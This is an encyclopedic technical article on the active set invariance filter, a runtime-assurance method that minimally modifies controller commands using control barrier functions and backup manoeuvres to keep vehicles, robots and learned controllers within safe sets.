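# The Active Set Invariance Filter (ASIF): keeping a controlled system safe with the smallest change to its commands

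## What the filter does and where it came from

An active set invariance filter (ASIF) is control software that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest command that keeps the machine within a set of states from which it can stay safe. Engineers have applied it to two-wheeled vehicles, robot arms and walking exoskeletons, and more recently to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It is one form of runtime assurance (RTA), the practice of checking a controller's commands during operation and changing those that would make the system unsafe.

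Run time assurance (RTA) is needed when a controller is too complex to verify and the machine must not fail. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), designers in commercial aviation must show that safety holds for any failure likelier than about one in a billion flight hours. This is often infeasible for a neural network or a large, frequently revised program. With RTA, engineers leave the complex controller unverified and instead verify a smaller component downstream of it. The proof gets no harder as the controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes.

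Gurriet's doctoral thesis, *Applied Safety Critical Control* (2020), which gathers much of the work on ASIF, gives another reason for the split. Engineers usually make a machine safe by giving it only safe tasks. For example, an expert plans a factory arm's path in advance so that it hits nothing. But a self-driving car encounters roads that nobody planned for, so its designers have to describe all safe behaviour in general and enforce it while the car is driving, whatever its current task.

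### Inside the control loop

In an ordinary control loop, sensors measure the machine's state, a controller computes a command from it, and actuators such as motors carry out the command. The state, written x, is the list of numbers the model uses to predict what the machine will do next, typically positions and speeds. RTA adds a filter just before the actuators. The unverified controller, called the primary controller, may be a person, a program or a learned policy, and it outputs a desired command u_des. The filter takes in x and u_des and sends the machine a command u_act.

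The filter must keep the system safe and, subject to that, keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. Closeness is usually measured by the length of the difference between the two commands. The filter doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so the same filter can be used with a pilot or a neural network. It does need a model of the machine, including its actuator limits, and its safety guarantee holds only where that model is accurate.

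Hobbs and colleagues also advise against RTA when a simple controller would do the job or when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. The extra stage adds cost and more parts that can fail.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues compare the main designs using a vehicle driving straight at a wall, a simple example that shows what "safe" has to mean here. The state has two parts, position x₁ and speed x₂. The wall is at x₁ = 0 and the vehicle is on the negative side, so −x₁ is the distance left. Positive x₂ means motion towards the wall. The command u is the acceleration, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Position changes at the rate x₂ and speed at the rate u. Control engineers call this model a double integrator, and it also describes a spacecraft moving along a line.

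The only safety rule is that the vehicle must not go past the wall, which is written as φ(x) ≥ 0 with φ(x) = −x₁. The states that obey this rule form the allowable set, which here is every state with x₁ ≤ 0, at any speed.

Because the rule allows any speed, the vehicle can obey it and still be unable to avoid a crash. Suppose the vehicle is half a unit from the wall and moving toward it at speed 1.5. Under full braking, it needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 units of distance to stop, more than twice what it has. No permitted command can prevent the crash, and even with full braking the vehicle will hit the wall at a speed of about 1.1.

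By the same calculation, full braking from speed x₂ takes a distance of x₂²/2, so the vehicle can still stop in time as long as x₂²/2 ≤ −x₁, where −x₁ is its distance from the wall. The curve x₂² = −2x₁ therefore gives the highest safe speed at each position. The vehicle may travel at speed 2 when it is two units from the wall and at speed 1 when it is half a unit away, and it must be at rest when it reaches the wall. In allowable states above the curve, the vehicle has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

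A filter that checked only the allowable set would step in too late. It has to keep the vehicle in a control-invariant set, a set of states in which some permitted command can always keep the system. The parked states (x₂ = 0, x₁ ≤ 0) form one such set, since u = 0 holds the vehicle where it is. A filter that enforced this set would be perfectly safe and would never let a parked vehicle move. The largest control-invariant subset of the allowable set is called the viability kernel, and for the vehicle it has an exact formula. It contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0, with

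- h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² when the vehicle is moving towards the wall (x₂ > 0);
- h(x) = −x₁ when it is at rest or moving away (x₂ ≤ 0).

Gurriet states that staying in the viability kernel is necessary for lasting safety, and that staying in any control-invariant subset of the allowable set is sufficient. A designer who cannot compute the kernel may therefore use a smaller control-invariant subset. The subset that the filter enforces is called the safe set. If it is small, the filter intervenes in states where the machine was in no danger.

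A few lines of algebra give the best safe set for the vehicle, but that set may be impossible to compute for a machine with a dozen or more state variables. ASIF therefore comes in two forms. The explicit form uses a formula for the safe set, while the implicit form checks whether a state is safe by simulating a fixed recovery manoeuvre.

### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

The older method for keeping a machine inside its safe set is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues described in technical reports at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. When a monitor detects an imminent safety violation, a switch disconnects the primary controller and connects a backup controller, a fixed recovery law that engineers have usually verified in advance.

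Hobbs and colleagues simulated the vehicle starting at rest, 1.75 units from the wall, with a primary controller that constantly commands full throttle. Their filters ran ten times a second. By the formulas above, the vehicle reaches the braking limit halfway, 0.875 units from the wall, at a speed of about 1.32. Simplex leaves the throttle fully open until about that point and then brakes fully. An unlatched Simplex filter returns control as soon as the danger clears, and since the primary controller still commands full throttle, the command can flip rapidly between full throttle and full braking. This chatter wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched filter keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

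Instead of using such a switch, ASIF picks, at each instant, the command nearest to u_des that satisfies a barrier constraint, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. The constraint allows less throttle as the vehicle gets closer to the braking curve, so the filter eases off and then brakes progressively.

At the curve itself, ASIF and Simplex both brake fully, because no other command is safe there. Before the state reaches the curve, ASIF begins changing commands at points where Simplex would still leave the primary controller alone, and in the simulations ASIF was slightly more conservative. ASIF is usually described as "minimally invasive", but this is true only in the sense that it makes the smallest change at each instant that satisfies the barrier constraint. A designer can adjust how early the constraint begins to act through the strengthening function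 α.

Simplex is also easier to certify, because its switching logic is simple and its manoeuvres are known beforehand, whereas ASIF has to compute derivatives and solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. The first ASTM standard for RTA on unmanned aircraft, from 2017, followed the Simplex pattern. A 2021 revision allowed other kinds of filter.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design in service. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system predicts where its own recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft and acts when that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. It therefore needs no model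 of the primary controller, which in this case was the unconscious pilot.

The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" so that pilots would accept it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Keeping interventions small and late therefore also helps safety, because pilots are more likely to leave the system on.

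### From barrier functions to ASIF

The mathematics behind ASIF is much older than the name. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo gave a condition for a system to stay inside a set, which is that its motion must not point outwards at any point on the edge. This condition is awkward for a filter because it applies only on the edge, so the command will jump when the system gets there. Later work on barrier functions avoided the jump with a stricter rule that h could never decrease anywhere in the set. Under that rule, the vehicle would have to brake fully whenever it approached the wall, even from far away.

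In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) relaxed the rule to let h fall, but no faster than α(h), a rate that shrinks to zero at the edge. They showed that under mild conditions the relaxed rule still characterises invariance exactly, and gave conditions under which the resulting commands vary without jumps. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is always a permitted command that meets the relaxed rule.

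For the systems that Aaron Ames, Xiangru Xu, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada studied, the condition is linear in the command, so a computer can enforce it with a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints. Solvers can do this fast enough for a control loop. The four made safety a hard constraint and performance a soft one, so that safety takes priority when the two conflict. They tested this in simulation on lane keeping and on adaptive cruise control, where a driver may want to go faster than the car in front. Hobbs and colleagues trace the use of such programs for RTA to an earlier conference paper on cruise control, which Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada published in 2014.

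The phrase "active set invariance" became prominent in 2018. That April, *Towards a Framework for Realizable Safety Critical Control through Active Set Invariance* (Gurriet, Singletary and colleagues, 2018) addressed a weakness of the earlier theory, which assumed an exact model of the machine. The team formulated a condition that guarantees invariance when the dynamics are uncertain. Enforcing it directly means solving a hard optimisation problem, so they also found a way to make the problem convex and solve it in real time, and they tested the result on a Segway-like two-wheeled inverted pendulum. The team was Thomas Gurriet, Andrew Singletary, Jacob Reher, Laurent Ciarletta, Eric Feron and Ames, from Caltech, Georgia Tech and the LORIA laboratory in Nancy. Gurriet developed the mathematical methods and algorithms.

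A filter of this kind still needs a control-invariant set computed beforehand. In December 2018, Gurriet, Mark Mote, Ames and Feron proposed a way to avoid this requirement in *An Online Approach to Active Set Invariance*. Their filter keeps the system in states from which it can reach a small backup set. It calculates the limits on the command while the system is running, based on how a simulated backup trajectory responds to small changes in the state. They illustrated it only in simulation, on a linear inverted pendulum. Hobbs and colleagues credit the backup idea to the April paper, but it is the main subject of the December paper.

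Two papers from 2019 brought the theory closer to use on hardware. *Realizable Set Invariance Conditions for Cyber-Physical Systems* accounted for errors in sensing and actuation and for the delays of a digital controller that acts only at intervals. *A Scalable Controlled Set Invariance Framework with Practical Safety Guarantees* developed the backup approach further. Gurriet's Caltech thesis, with Ames as adviser and Feron on the committee, then joined the two lines of work. Its two main chapters cover explicit and implicit filtering, with applications to a Segway, an industrial arm, a quadrotor and a lower-body exoskeleton.

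### The name, and the relation to the CBF-QP

In the name ASIF, "active" modifies "set invariance". A set is invariant if the system never leaves it, and the filter actively enforces this by changing commands. The name does not come from active-set methods, a family of optimisation algorithms that solve problems such as QPs by working out which constraints hold with equality at the solution. ASIF can use any suitable QP solver.

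Usage in the field supports this reading. The 2018 papers describe enforcing set invariance, and Hobbs and colleagues list "active set invariance" among the aliases of RTA, next to "active safety" and "active collision avoidance". *Online Active Safety for Robotic Manipulators*, a 2019 paper by Singletary, Petter Nilsson, Gurriet and Ames, uses an "implicit active set invariance filter" as its method. The "active" in the name could be confused with the set of active constraints defined in Gurriet's thesis, which are those whose edge the system is touching at a given moment. The filter built on barrier constraints applies all of them throughout the safe set so that it need not wait for one to become active.

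The basic ASIF program is what other researchers call a CBF-QP. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (2023) introduces the filter as ASIF and notes that similar formulations are often called CBF-QPs. The Robotarium, a laboratory where remote users run their own code on a swarm of small robots, uses CBF-QPs to prevent collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues describe these as explicit ASIF. ASIF differs in emphasis from the 2017 programs, which included the performance goal in the optimisation. It takes a finished command from outside and finds only the nearest safe one.

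Other filters also work this way. In an article for *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues treat safety filters in general as a modular addition to any controller. The 2018 work contributed a way to handle uncertain dynamics that a computer can solve in real time, and the use of backup trajectories where nobody can write down a large safe set.

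## Filtering with a safe set computed in advance

In the explicit form of ASIF, engineers work out the safe set's formula h(x) before the machine runs, so the filter only has to evaluate h and its slope at the current state. The method applies to machines whose motion fits the equation x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x′ is the rate at which the state changes and u is the command. f(x) is the rate when the command is zero, and g(x) is how much each unit of command changes that rate. For the vehicle approaching the wall, f(x) = (x₂, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1).

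### From Nagumo's condition to the barrier constraint

By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

h′ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u.

The two coefficients are the Lie derivatives of h. L_f h is the rate at which h changes when the command is zero, and L_g h is how much each unit of command adds to that rate.

The vehicle's braking curve gives h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂². This single formula replaces the two-part formula for the viability kernel because the filter needs a smooth h. The resulting safe set leaves out only some harmless states in which the vehicle is backing away from the wall quickly. Both Lie derivatives equal −2x₂, so h′ = −2x₂(1 + u). While the vehicle moves towards the wall, full braking (u = −1) holds h constant, and any command with u > −1 makes h fall.

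In terms of h, Nagumo's condition requires h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. It guarantees invariance only if the slope of h is nonzero at the edge. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, discusses the counterexample h = x³ with x′ = −1. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and h′ = −3x² is zero at the edge, so the condition holds there, but the state still leaves the set.

Even with a well-chosen h, the condition applies only at the edge, so the vehicle's command would jump from full throttle to full braking there. A digital filter would probably miss the edge. At a speed of 1.3 and ten updates a second, the vehicle moves 0.13 units between measurements, so a measured state will almost never lie exactly on the edge. Past the edge, the condition does not restrict the command.

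The remedy is to apply a looser condition everywhere in the safe set, which tightens to Nagumo's at the edge:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

This is the barrier constraint in full. With α(s) = 2s, h can fall no faster than h′ = −2h. At that rate, it drops to about 14% of its value in one unit of time and never reaches zero. Konda and colleagues prove the general case by comparing h with the solution of the one-variable equation w′ = −α(w) that starts at zero. If w can never become negative, neither can h. They also identify the widest class of functions α for which this argument works, including some that are not increasing.

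If a disturbance pushes the state outside the set, h and α(h) are both negative, so the constraint requires h to rise. The filter therefore steers the state back whenever the actuators are strong enough, which they never are for the vehicle beyond its braking curve.

### The quadratic program

At each update, the filter solves the following problem:

- minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands within the actuator limits;
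- subject to L_f hᵢ(x) + L_g hᵢ(x)·u + αᵢ(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for every i.

There may be several functions hᵢ, for example one for each side of a polygon. At a measured state, the Lie derivatives and αᵢ(hᵢ) are plain numbers, so each constraint is linear in u and the problem is a QP.

For the vehicle, the constraint is −2x₂(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0, as Hobbs and colleagues derive it. When the vehicle is moving towards the wall, this simplifies to an upper limit on the throttle:

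u ≤ α(h)/(2x₂) − 1.

The table gives the filter's output when the primary controller asks for full throttle, u_des = 1.

| State (x₁, x₂) | h | Limit on u with α(s) = 2s | u_act with α(s) = 2s | u_act with α(s) = s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.5) | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With α(s) = 2s, the slow vehicle one unit from the wall keeps its full throttle. At the same distance and twice the speed, it has to coast. At half a unit from the wall and speed 1, it is on the braking curve and has to brake fully, whatever α is. With a flatter α, the filter intervenes earlier. For α(s) = s, it reduces the slow vehicle's throttle in the first case and brakes at half strength in the second.

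With a steeper α, the filter intervenes later and more abruptly. For example, one unit from the wall, the highest safe speed is about 1.41. The filter starts to reduce full throttle there at a speed of 0.45 with α(s) = s, at 0.73 with α(s) = 2s and at 1.23 with α(s) = 10s.

The QP finds the point nearest to u_des in a region with flat sides. If u_des breaks only one constraint, a shortcut is to move it straight to that constraint's boundary, which takes one line of arithmetic. In *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, Goel (2026) works out when this shortcut gives the QP's exact solution for any number of broken constraints. The shortcut can fail by breaking a constraint that u_des satisfied, or by forcing the command onto a boundary that the nearest safe command does not touch, which can give a safe command that is not the nearest one. Goel proves that if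 the broken constraints are linearly independent, the shortcut is exact if and only if neither failure occurs, and a filter can check for both in real time.

If the check fails, Goel's method tries every combination of constraints that contains no more constraints than the command has components. With two components and ten constraints, there are at most 56 combinations, each solved by direct algebra. In simulation, the method ran faster than a standard QP solver. The speed helps on small processors, but the method assumes that a safe command exists.

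### What "minimally invasive" means

The smallest change at a given instant depends on which barrier constraints the designer chooses. In the second row of the table, coasting and half-strength braking are both "minimal", each for a different value of α. Safety requires less than either, because from that state the vehicle could hold full throttle for another quarter of a unit, reach a speed of about 1.22, and still stop at the wall by braking fully.

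The QP does not minimise interference over a whole run either. A small change now may lead to a state that needs a large one later, and the objective does not account for this. Hobbs and colleagues mention the integral of the deviation over time as another possible measure, but a filter that minimised it would have to predict the primary controller's future commands. The result also depends on how the designer measures the distance between commands. If one command component is a steering angle in radians and another is a force in newtons, their relative weights determine which one the filter changes more.

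### When no command satisfies the constraints

The guarantee holds only if the QP has a solution at every state in the safe set. The QP can lack a solution for several reasons, each of which needs its own remedy.

The simplest failure occurs when the command does not appear in the constraint. Suppose a designer skips the braking calculation and uses the safety rule itself, h = −x₁. Then h′ = −x₂ and L_g h = 0, so the constraint becomes −x₂ + α(−x₁) ≥ 0. In any given state, the command cannot change whether this holds. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, even unlimited acceleration would not help, because the command affects position only through speed and the constraint includes only the first derivative of position.

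Higher-order barrier functions deal with this by applying the construction twice. The left-hand side of the failed constraint becomes a new function to keep non-negative. With α(s) = s, this function is h₁ = −x₁ − x₂, which is non-negative when the vehicle's speed is no greater than its distance from the wall. Its rate of change, −x₂ − u, does contain the command u, so the filter can enforce the new constraint.

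The new function can still fail when the actuators have limits. At 1.5 units from the wall and speed 1.5, h₁ is zero and the constraint requires u ≤ −1.5, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The QP has no solution, although the vehicle needs only 1.125 units to stop. At distance 3 and speed 3, h₁ is also zero, but a crash is already unavoidable. The set h₁ ≥ 0 is therefore not control invariant, and no choice of α changes that, so the designer has to find a different set.

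A control-invariant set can also fail if α is too strict. In some machines, h falls for a while inside the set even under the best permitted command, and α(h) must be at least as large as the rate of that fall. This problem never arises for the vehicle with h = −2x₁ − x₂², because full braking always holds h constant.

Several constraints can conflict even if each can be satisfied alone. If a truck is closing in from behind, avoiding the wall may require u ≤ −0.5 while avoiding the truck requires u ≥ 0.2. The formal condition in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial tests the constraints one at a time, so it would not detect this conflict. The designer needs a set in which every state has a command that satisfies all the constraints at once.

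To handle a badly chosen α, Gurriet relaxes the QP by replacing α(h) with a coefficient times h. The solver can raise the coefficient above its preferred value, with a penalty weighted by a number M. At the edge of the set, h is zero, so raising the coefficient does not loosen the safety condition there. The relaxed QP therefore always has a solution if the set is control invariant.

The relaxed filter also changes the answer in states where the original program had a solution. For the vehicle at (−1, 1) with a preferred coefficient of 2, the original filter gives u = 0. The relaxed filter gives u = 1/(1 + 4M), which is 0.2 when M = 1 and about 0.005 when M = 50. A large M keeps the behaviour close to what the designer intended.

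No formulation covers every disturbance, and Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller ready for any moment when the solver finds no solution.

### Why large safe sets are hard to compute

Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large control-invariant set the key challenge of the explicit method. The most direct approach is to compute the viability kernel by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation whose solution gives the states from which the system can stay safe. Solvers use a grid that covers the whole state space. With 100 points per state variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the vehicle, a trillion for a machine with six state variables, and 10²⁴ for one with twelve.

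Other methods avoid the grid by restricting the shape of the set. Sum-of-squares optimisation searches for a polynomial h and suits machines with polynomial dynamics, but its solvers are slow and the sets it finds may be much smaller than the kernel. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that a barrier function is easier to obtain than a full Hamilton–Jacobi solution, but generally covers only part of the largest safe set and is still difficult to construct for nonlinear systems.

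Gurriet's own algorithm looks for a convex set with flat faces. It fixes rays from a central point, places one corner on each ray, and moves the corners in or out to make the set as large as possible. Each face must have a permitted command that keeps the motion from pointing outwards anywhere on that face. For an inverted pendulum with two state variables and 150 corners, the computation took about two seconds and came close to the largest convex set inside the viability kernel. Gurriet does not prove that the algorithm always converges, and acknowledges that sets of this kind become conservative when there are many state variables.

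A set with 150 faces would give the QP 150 barrier constraints. Gurriet reduces the computation by keeping only the few with the smallest hᵢ. The safety guarantee still holds as long as the filter keeps at least as many constraints as can have hᵢ = 0 at the same time, which is two for the pendulum.

For linear systems, recent work has made much larger problems practical. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) converts any convex control-invariant set with the origin inside it into a barrier function. The function is 1 minus the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state, so it is 1 at the origin, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge. Engineers can therefore use existing methods to compute the set, and a single parameter s serves the same purpose as α. With s = 0.2,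 the safety margin may shrink by at most 20% per time step, while with s = 1 the filter acts only at the edge.

They tested this in simulation on a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables. Computing a set took about one second, while a classical method had not finished after 24 hours. However, the classical method was computing the largest possible set, while the fast one computed an inner approximation, which is enough for a filter if the approximation is good. On a real electric motor with two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues solved the QP in advance for all possible inputs, so the processor only had to look up the answer. The look-up took at most 28.04 microseconds of a 150-microsecond cycle.

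These results depend on linear dynamics and convex constraints. For nonlinear systems, Wabersich and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi methods are usually limited to fewer than six state variables. Computing a safe set in advance therefore remains difficult for larger nonlinear systems, which is the problem that led to the implicit form of ASIF.

### Uncertain parameters, sensor error and delay

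A safe set computed for one model may be unsafe for a slightly different machine. Suppose the vehicle's brakes and engine deliver anywhere between 80% and 120% of the commanded acceleration. At half a unit from the wall and speed 1, stopping in time with the weakest brakes would require a command of −1.25, which is out of range. The designer has to assume the weakest brakes and use the smaller set −1.6x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0, in which a vehicle at speed 1 must be at least 0.625 units from the wall.

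The filter must satisfy the barrier constraint for every possible value of the uncertain parameters, which generally means infinitely many constraints. If the uncertainty is a disturbance that enters the equations linearly and lies in a region with flat sides, it is enough to check the region's corners, so Hobbs and colleagues add one constraint per corner.

Parameters such as mass usually enter the dynamics nonlinearly. Gurriet handles them by bounding the coefficients L_f h and L_g h with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Finding the worst case over those bounds is a small linear program, and its dual adds only linear constraints to the filter, so the problem remains a QP. The filter becomes more cautious because the bounds include combinations of values that cannot occur. It may then have no permitted command at the edge of a set that was control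 invariant for the exact model, so Gurriet computes the set with the same bounds the filter uses.

Sensor error requires a similar step. If the true state may lie anywhere in a small box around the measured one, the filter allows only commands that are safe for every state in the box. *Realizable Set Invariance Conditions for Cyber-Physical Systems* illustrated this using a ground robot with noisy perception.

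Sampling can make the filter unsafe even with perfect sensors. Suppose the vehicle is parked 0.001 units from the wall. Its speed is zero, so L_g h = 0 and the barrier constraint permits any command, including full throttle. A continuous filter would correct the command as soon as the vehicle moved. A filter that holds each command for 0.1 seconds would let the vehicle travel 0.005 units, which is far enough to hit the wall.

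Gurriet treats the motion between updates as additional sensor error. The box grows by the furthest the state could travel from the measurement before the next command takes effect, including during the time needed to compute that command. A slower loop therefore makes the box larger and permits fewer commands. In a simulation of the inverted pendulum with updates every 0.1 seconds, a filter that accounted only for parameter uncertainty let the pendulum leave the safe set, while one that also accounted for sampling kept it inside.

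### Tests on a Segway

Gurriet tested both kinds of allowance on a modified Segway. A third wheel held it upright so it could move only forwards and backwards, much like the vehicle in the example but with friction. It had to stay within 3 metres of its starting point and below 3 metres per second. The primary controller constantly commanded the maximum motor current of 20 amperes, which would have driven the Segway outside these limits.

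Gurriet computed the first safe set for a mass between 70 and 75 kg. The empty machine had an effective mass of about 73 kg and stayed inside the set. With a 57 kg weight on board, it left both the set and the permitted range. By Gurriet's figures, the extra weight cuts the braking that the motors can provide from about 1.6 to 0.9 metres per second squared, so the filter began to brake too late. When the QP no longer had a solution, a simple braking law took over, but it could not keep the machine within the permitted range either. Gurriet then computed a set for 70 to 130 kg, and the filter kept the machine safe with and without the load.

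These few runs, on a machine with two state variables, are not enough to estimate how often such a filter would fail in use. They do confirm that the guarantee holds for the range of models the designer allowed for and can fail outside it.

For the sampling tests, Gurriet computed a safe set for a filter that updates at least every 0.01 seconds, with allowances of about 3 centimetres in position and 3 centimetres per second in speed. The machine stayed inside this set when the filter ran at that rate. When the filter ran only every 0.1 seconds, the machine left the set, with or without the relaxed program. Leaving the set is less serious than breaking the limits on position or speed. With a set computed for updates every 0.1 seconds, the machine stayed inside in every run.

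## Filtering with a simulated backup manoeuvre

For the implicit form of ASIF, the designer supplies a backup controller, such as full braking, and a small backup set in which that controller provably keeps the machine safe. The current state is safe if a simulation of the backup controller, started from that state, reaches the backup set without breaking a safety rule. Later papers mostly call this a backup control barrier function, or backup CBF.

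### The safe backward image

Each simulation covers a fixed length of time T, called the horizon. The safe backward image is the set of all states from which the backup controller reaches the backup set within T without leaving the allowable set.

For the vehicle approaching the wall, Hobbs and colleagues use full braking (u = −1) as the backup controller. Their backup set contains the states in which the vehicle has not passed the wall and is not moving towards it. Full braking removes one unit of speed per unit of time, so the vehicle reaches this set within time T only if its speed is at most T. The safe backward image therefore consists of the states within the braking curve at speeds up to T. With T = 1, the filter would limit the vehicle's speed to 1 even a hundred units from the wall.

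If the backup set is invariant under the backup controller, so is the safe backward image. When the machine starts in the image and follows the backup controller for a short time s, the rest of the original path is still allowable and ends in the backup set. The machine then stays in the backup set, which is itself allowable. A new simulation of length T from the state reached after time s therefore passes the test, so that state is also in the image. Since the backup controller uses only permitted commands, the image is a control-invariant set, and a filter can enforce it.

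Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) use a similar argument in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* to show that lengthening the horizon never shrinks the set. They also point out that the braking-distance formula for a vehicle like this one is a backup CBF solved by hand. For most machines nobody can solve it by hand, so the computer has to simulate the backup manoeuvre.

### One cycle of the filter

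At each update, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state and records points along the path. It also has to know how a command applied now would move each of those points. For this it computes a sensitivity matrix Q(t), which gives the shift in the state at time t for a small change in the state now. The matrix starts as the identity, Q(0) = I, and follows

Q′ = Df_cl·Q,

where Df_cl contains the partial derivatives of the machine's dynamics under the backup controller, taken at the simulated point. For the vehicle, Q(t) has the rows (1, t) and (0, 1). The t in the first row means that one extra unit of speed now moves the position at time t by t units.

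If x_t is the simulated state at time t, the barrier constraint for that point is

∇φ(x_t)·Q(t)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(φ(x_t)) ≥ 0.

The endpoint gets a similar constraint, with the backup set's function in place of φ. All of these constraints are linear in u, so the filter can pass them to the same QP as in the explicit form.

Suppose the vehicle is at (−1, 1), the primary controller commands full throttle, α(s) = 2s and T = 2. Under full braking, the distance left at time t is 1 − t + t²/2. The constraint becomes −(1 + tu) + 2(1 − t + t²/2) ≥ 0, which simplifies to

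u ≤ 1/t − 2 + t.

| Time t | Distance left on the simulated path | Limit on u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The limit is tightest at t = 1, when the simulated vehicle comes to rest before backing away. The endpoint constraint on speed only requires u ≤ 2. The filter therefore sends u = 0, and the vehicle coasts, as it did under the explicit filter.

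### Gaps between the sampled points

The constraint should hold at every moment of the simulated path, but a computer can only impose it at some of them. If the filter sampled only t = 0.5, 1.5 and 2, it would miss the tightest moment and allow a throttle of about 0.17.

Closer to the wall, the same gap between sampled points could cause the filter to miss a crash. If the vehicle starts 0.45 units away at speed 1, full braking carries it 0.05 units past the wall at t = 1. It is 0.075 units short of the wall at t = 0.5 and t = 1.5, and further back at t = 2, so all the sampled points look safe.

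Gurriet closes the gap by requiring a margin ε at the sampled points:

ε ≥ L_h·L_φ·η/2.

Here η is the longest interval between samples, L_φ is the fastest rate at which the state can move under the backup controller, and L_h is the steepest slope of the safety function. Every moment is within η/2 of a sample, so the state differs from its value at that sample by at most L_φ·η/2, and the safety function differs by at most L_h·L_φ·η/2.

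If the vehicle's speed stays between −1 and 1, then L_h = 1 and L_φ ≈ 1.41. Samples one unit of time apart require a margin of 0.71, which is more than the distance left at t = 0.5. Samples 0.01 apart require a margin of only 0.007, and the filter then commands about −0.014 instead of 0. Hobbs and colleagues consider plain sampling good enough for most practical purposes, which is reasonable when the samples are this dense.

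### Whether the QP always has a solution

The backup command may violate some constraints in the form above, even though it keeps the machine in the safe backward image. For example, at (−0.5, 1) on the braking curve, full braking stops the vehicle exactly at the wall, but the constraint at t = 0.5 requires u ≤ −1.5, which is stronger than full braking. No straight-line α fixes this on the curve, because the simulated distance always shrinks faster than α allows just before the vehicle stops. An α that is infinitely steep at zero, such as √(2s), would work for this vehicle.

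Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the clock time of each future point instead of its distance ahead of the present. If the vehicle follows the backup controller, its predicted position at noon does not change as noon approaches. The rate of change is therefore zero, so the constraint holds for any α. They prove that the backup command then satisfies all the path constraints throughout the safe set, and the endpoint constraint too if α is suitable inside the backup set. The QP therefore always has a solution. For the vehicle at (−0.5, 1), this version brakes fully, as it should. At (−1, 1), it is a little more cautious than the first version, braking lightly instead of coasting.

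### Choosing the backup law and the horizon

A poor backup controller makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be. If the vehicle's backup used only half its braking power, the stopping distance from speed x₂ would double to x₂², and the highest speed allowed one unit from the wall would fall from 1.41 to 1. Chen and colleagues compared the safe sets from backup CBFs with those from Hamilton–Jacobi and sum-of-squares methods, and concluded that a good backup policy gives a set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems.

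The vehicle is a favourable case because full braking is the best possible recovery. This helps explain why the explicit and implicit versions of each filter behaved very similarly in Hobbs and colleagues' comparison of Simplex and ASIF. The filters differed more in what the designer had to supply, since explicit ASIF was the only one of the four that needed no backup controller.

For other machines, designers usually build the backup set from a configuration they know to be safe, such as a ground vehicle at rest or a fixed-wing aircraft flying in a circle. For a machine that balances, they often use a small region around the balance point in which a simple feedback law is provably stable. The backup law must also be smooth for the sensitivity calculation, so it has to approach the actuator limits gradually.

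A more ambitious approach computes the recovery by optimal control, which gives the largest safe backward image for a given backup set and horizon. Solving the optimal control problem inside every simulation is usually too slow, and the solution is rarely smooth. For an inverted pendulum, Gurriet instead solved it in advance on a grid of 200 by 200 states and fitted a neural network with two hidden layers of 35 units to the solutions. The network's safe set covered most of the optimal one, and its derivatives took little computation.

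Hobbs and colleagues note that if a backup controller fails to find a safe path, the machine can follow the last path that passed the check. The backup controller can therefore be an unverified program, as long as a verified monitor checks each path it proposes.

A longer horizon enlarges the set but takes longer to simulate, and errors in the model have more time to build up. One remedy is to use a larger backup set, which the machine can reach sooner. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, a 2026 paper, shows how to compute such a set in advance, together with an extended backup controller that keeps the machine inside it.

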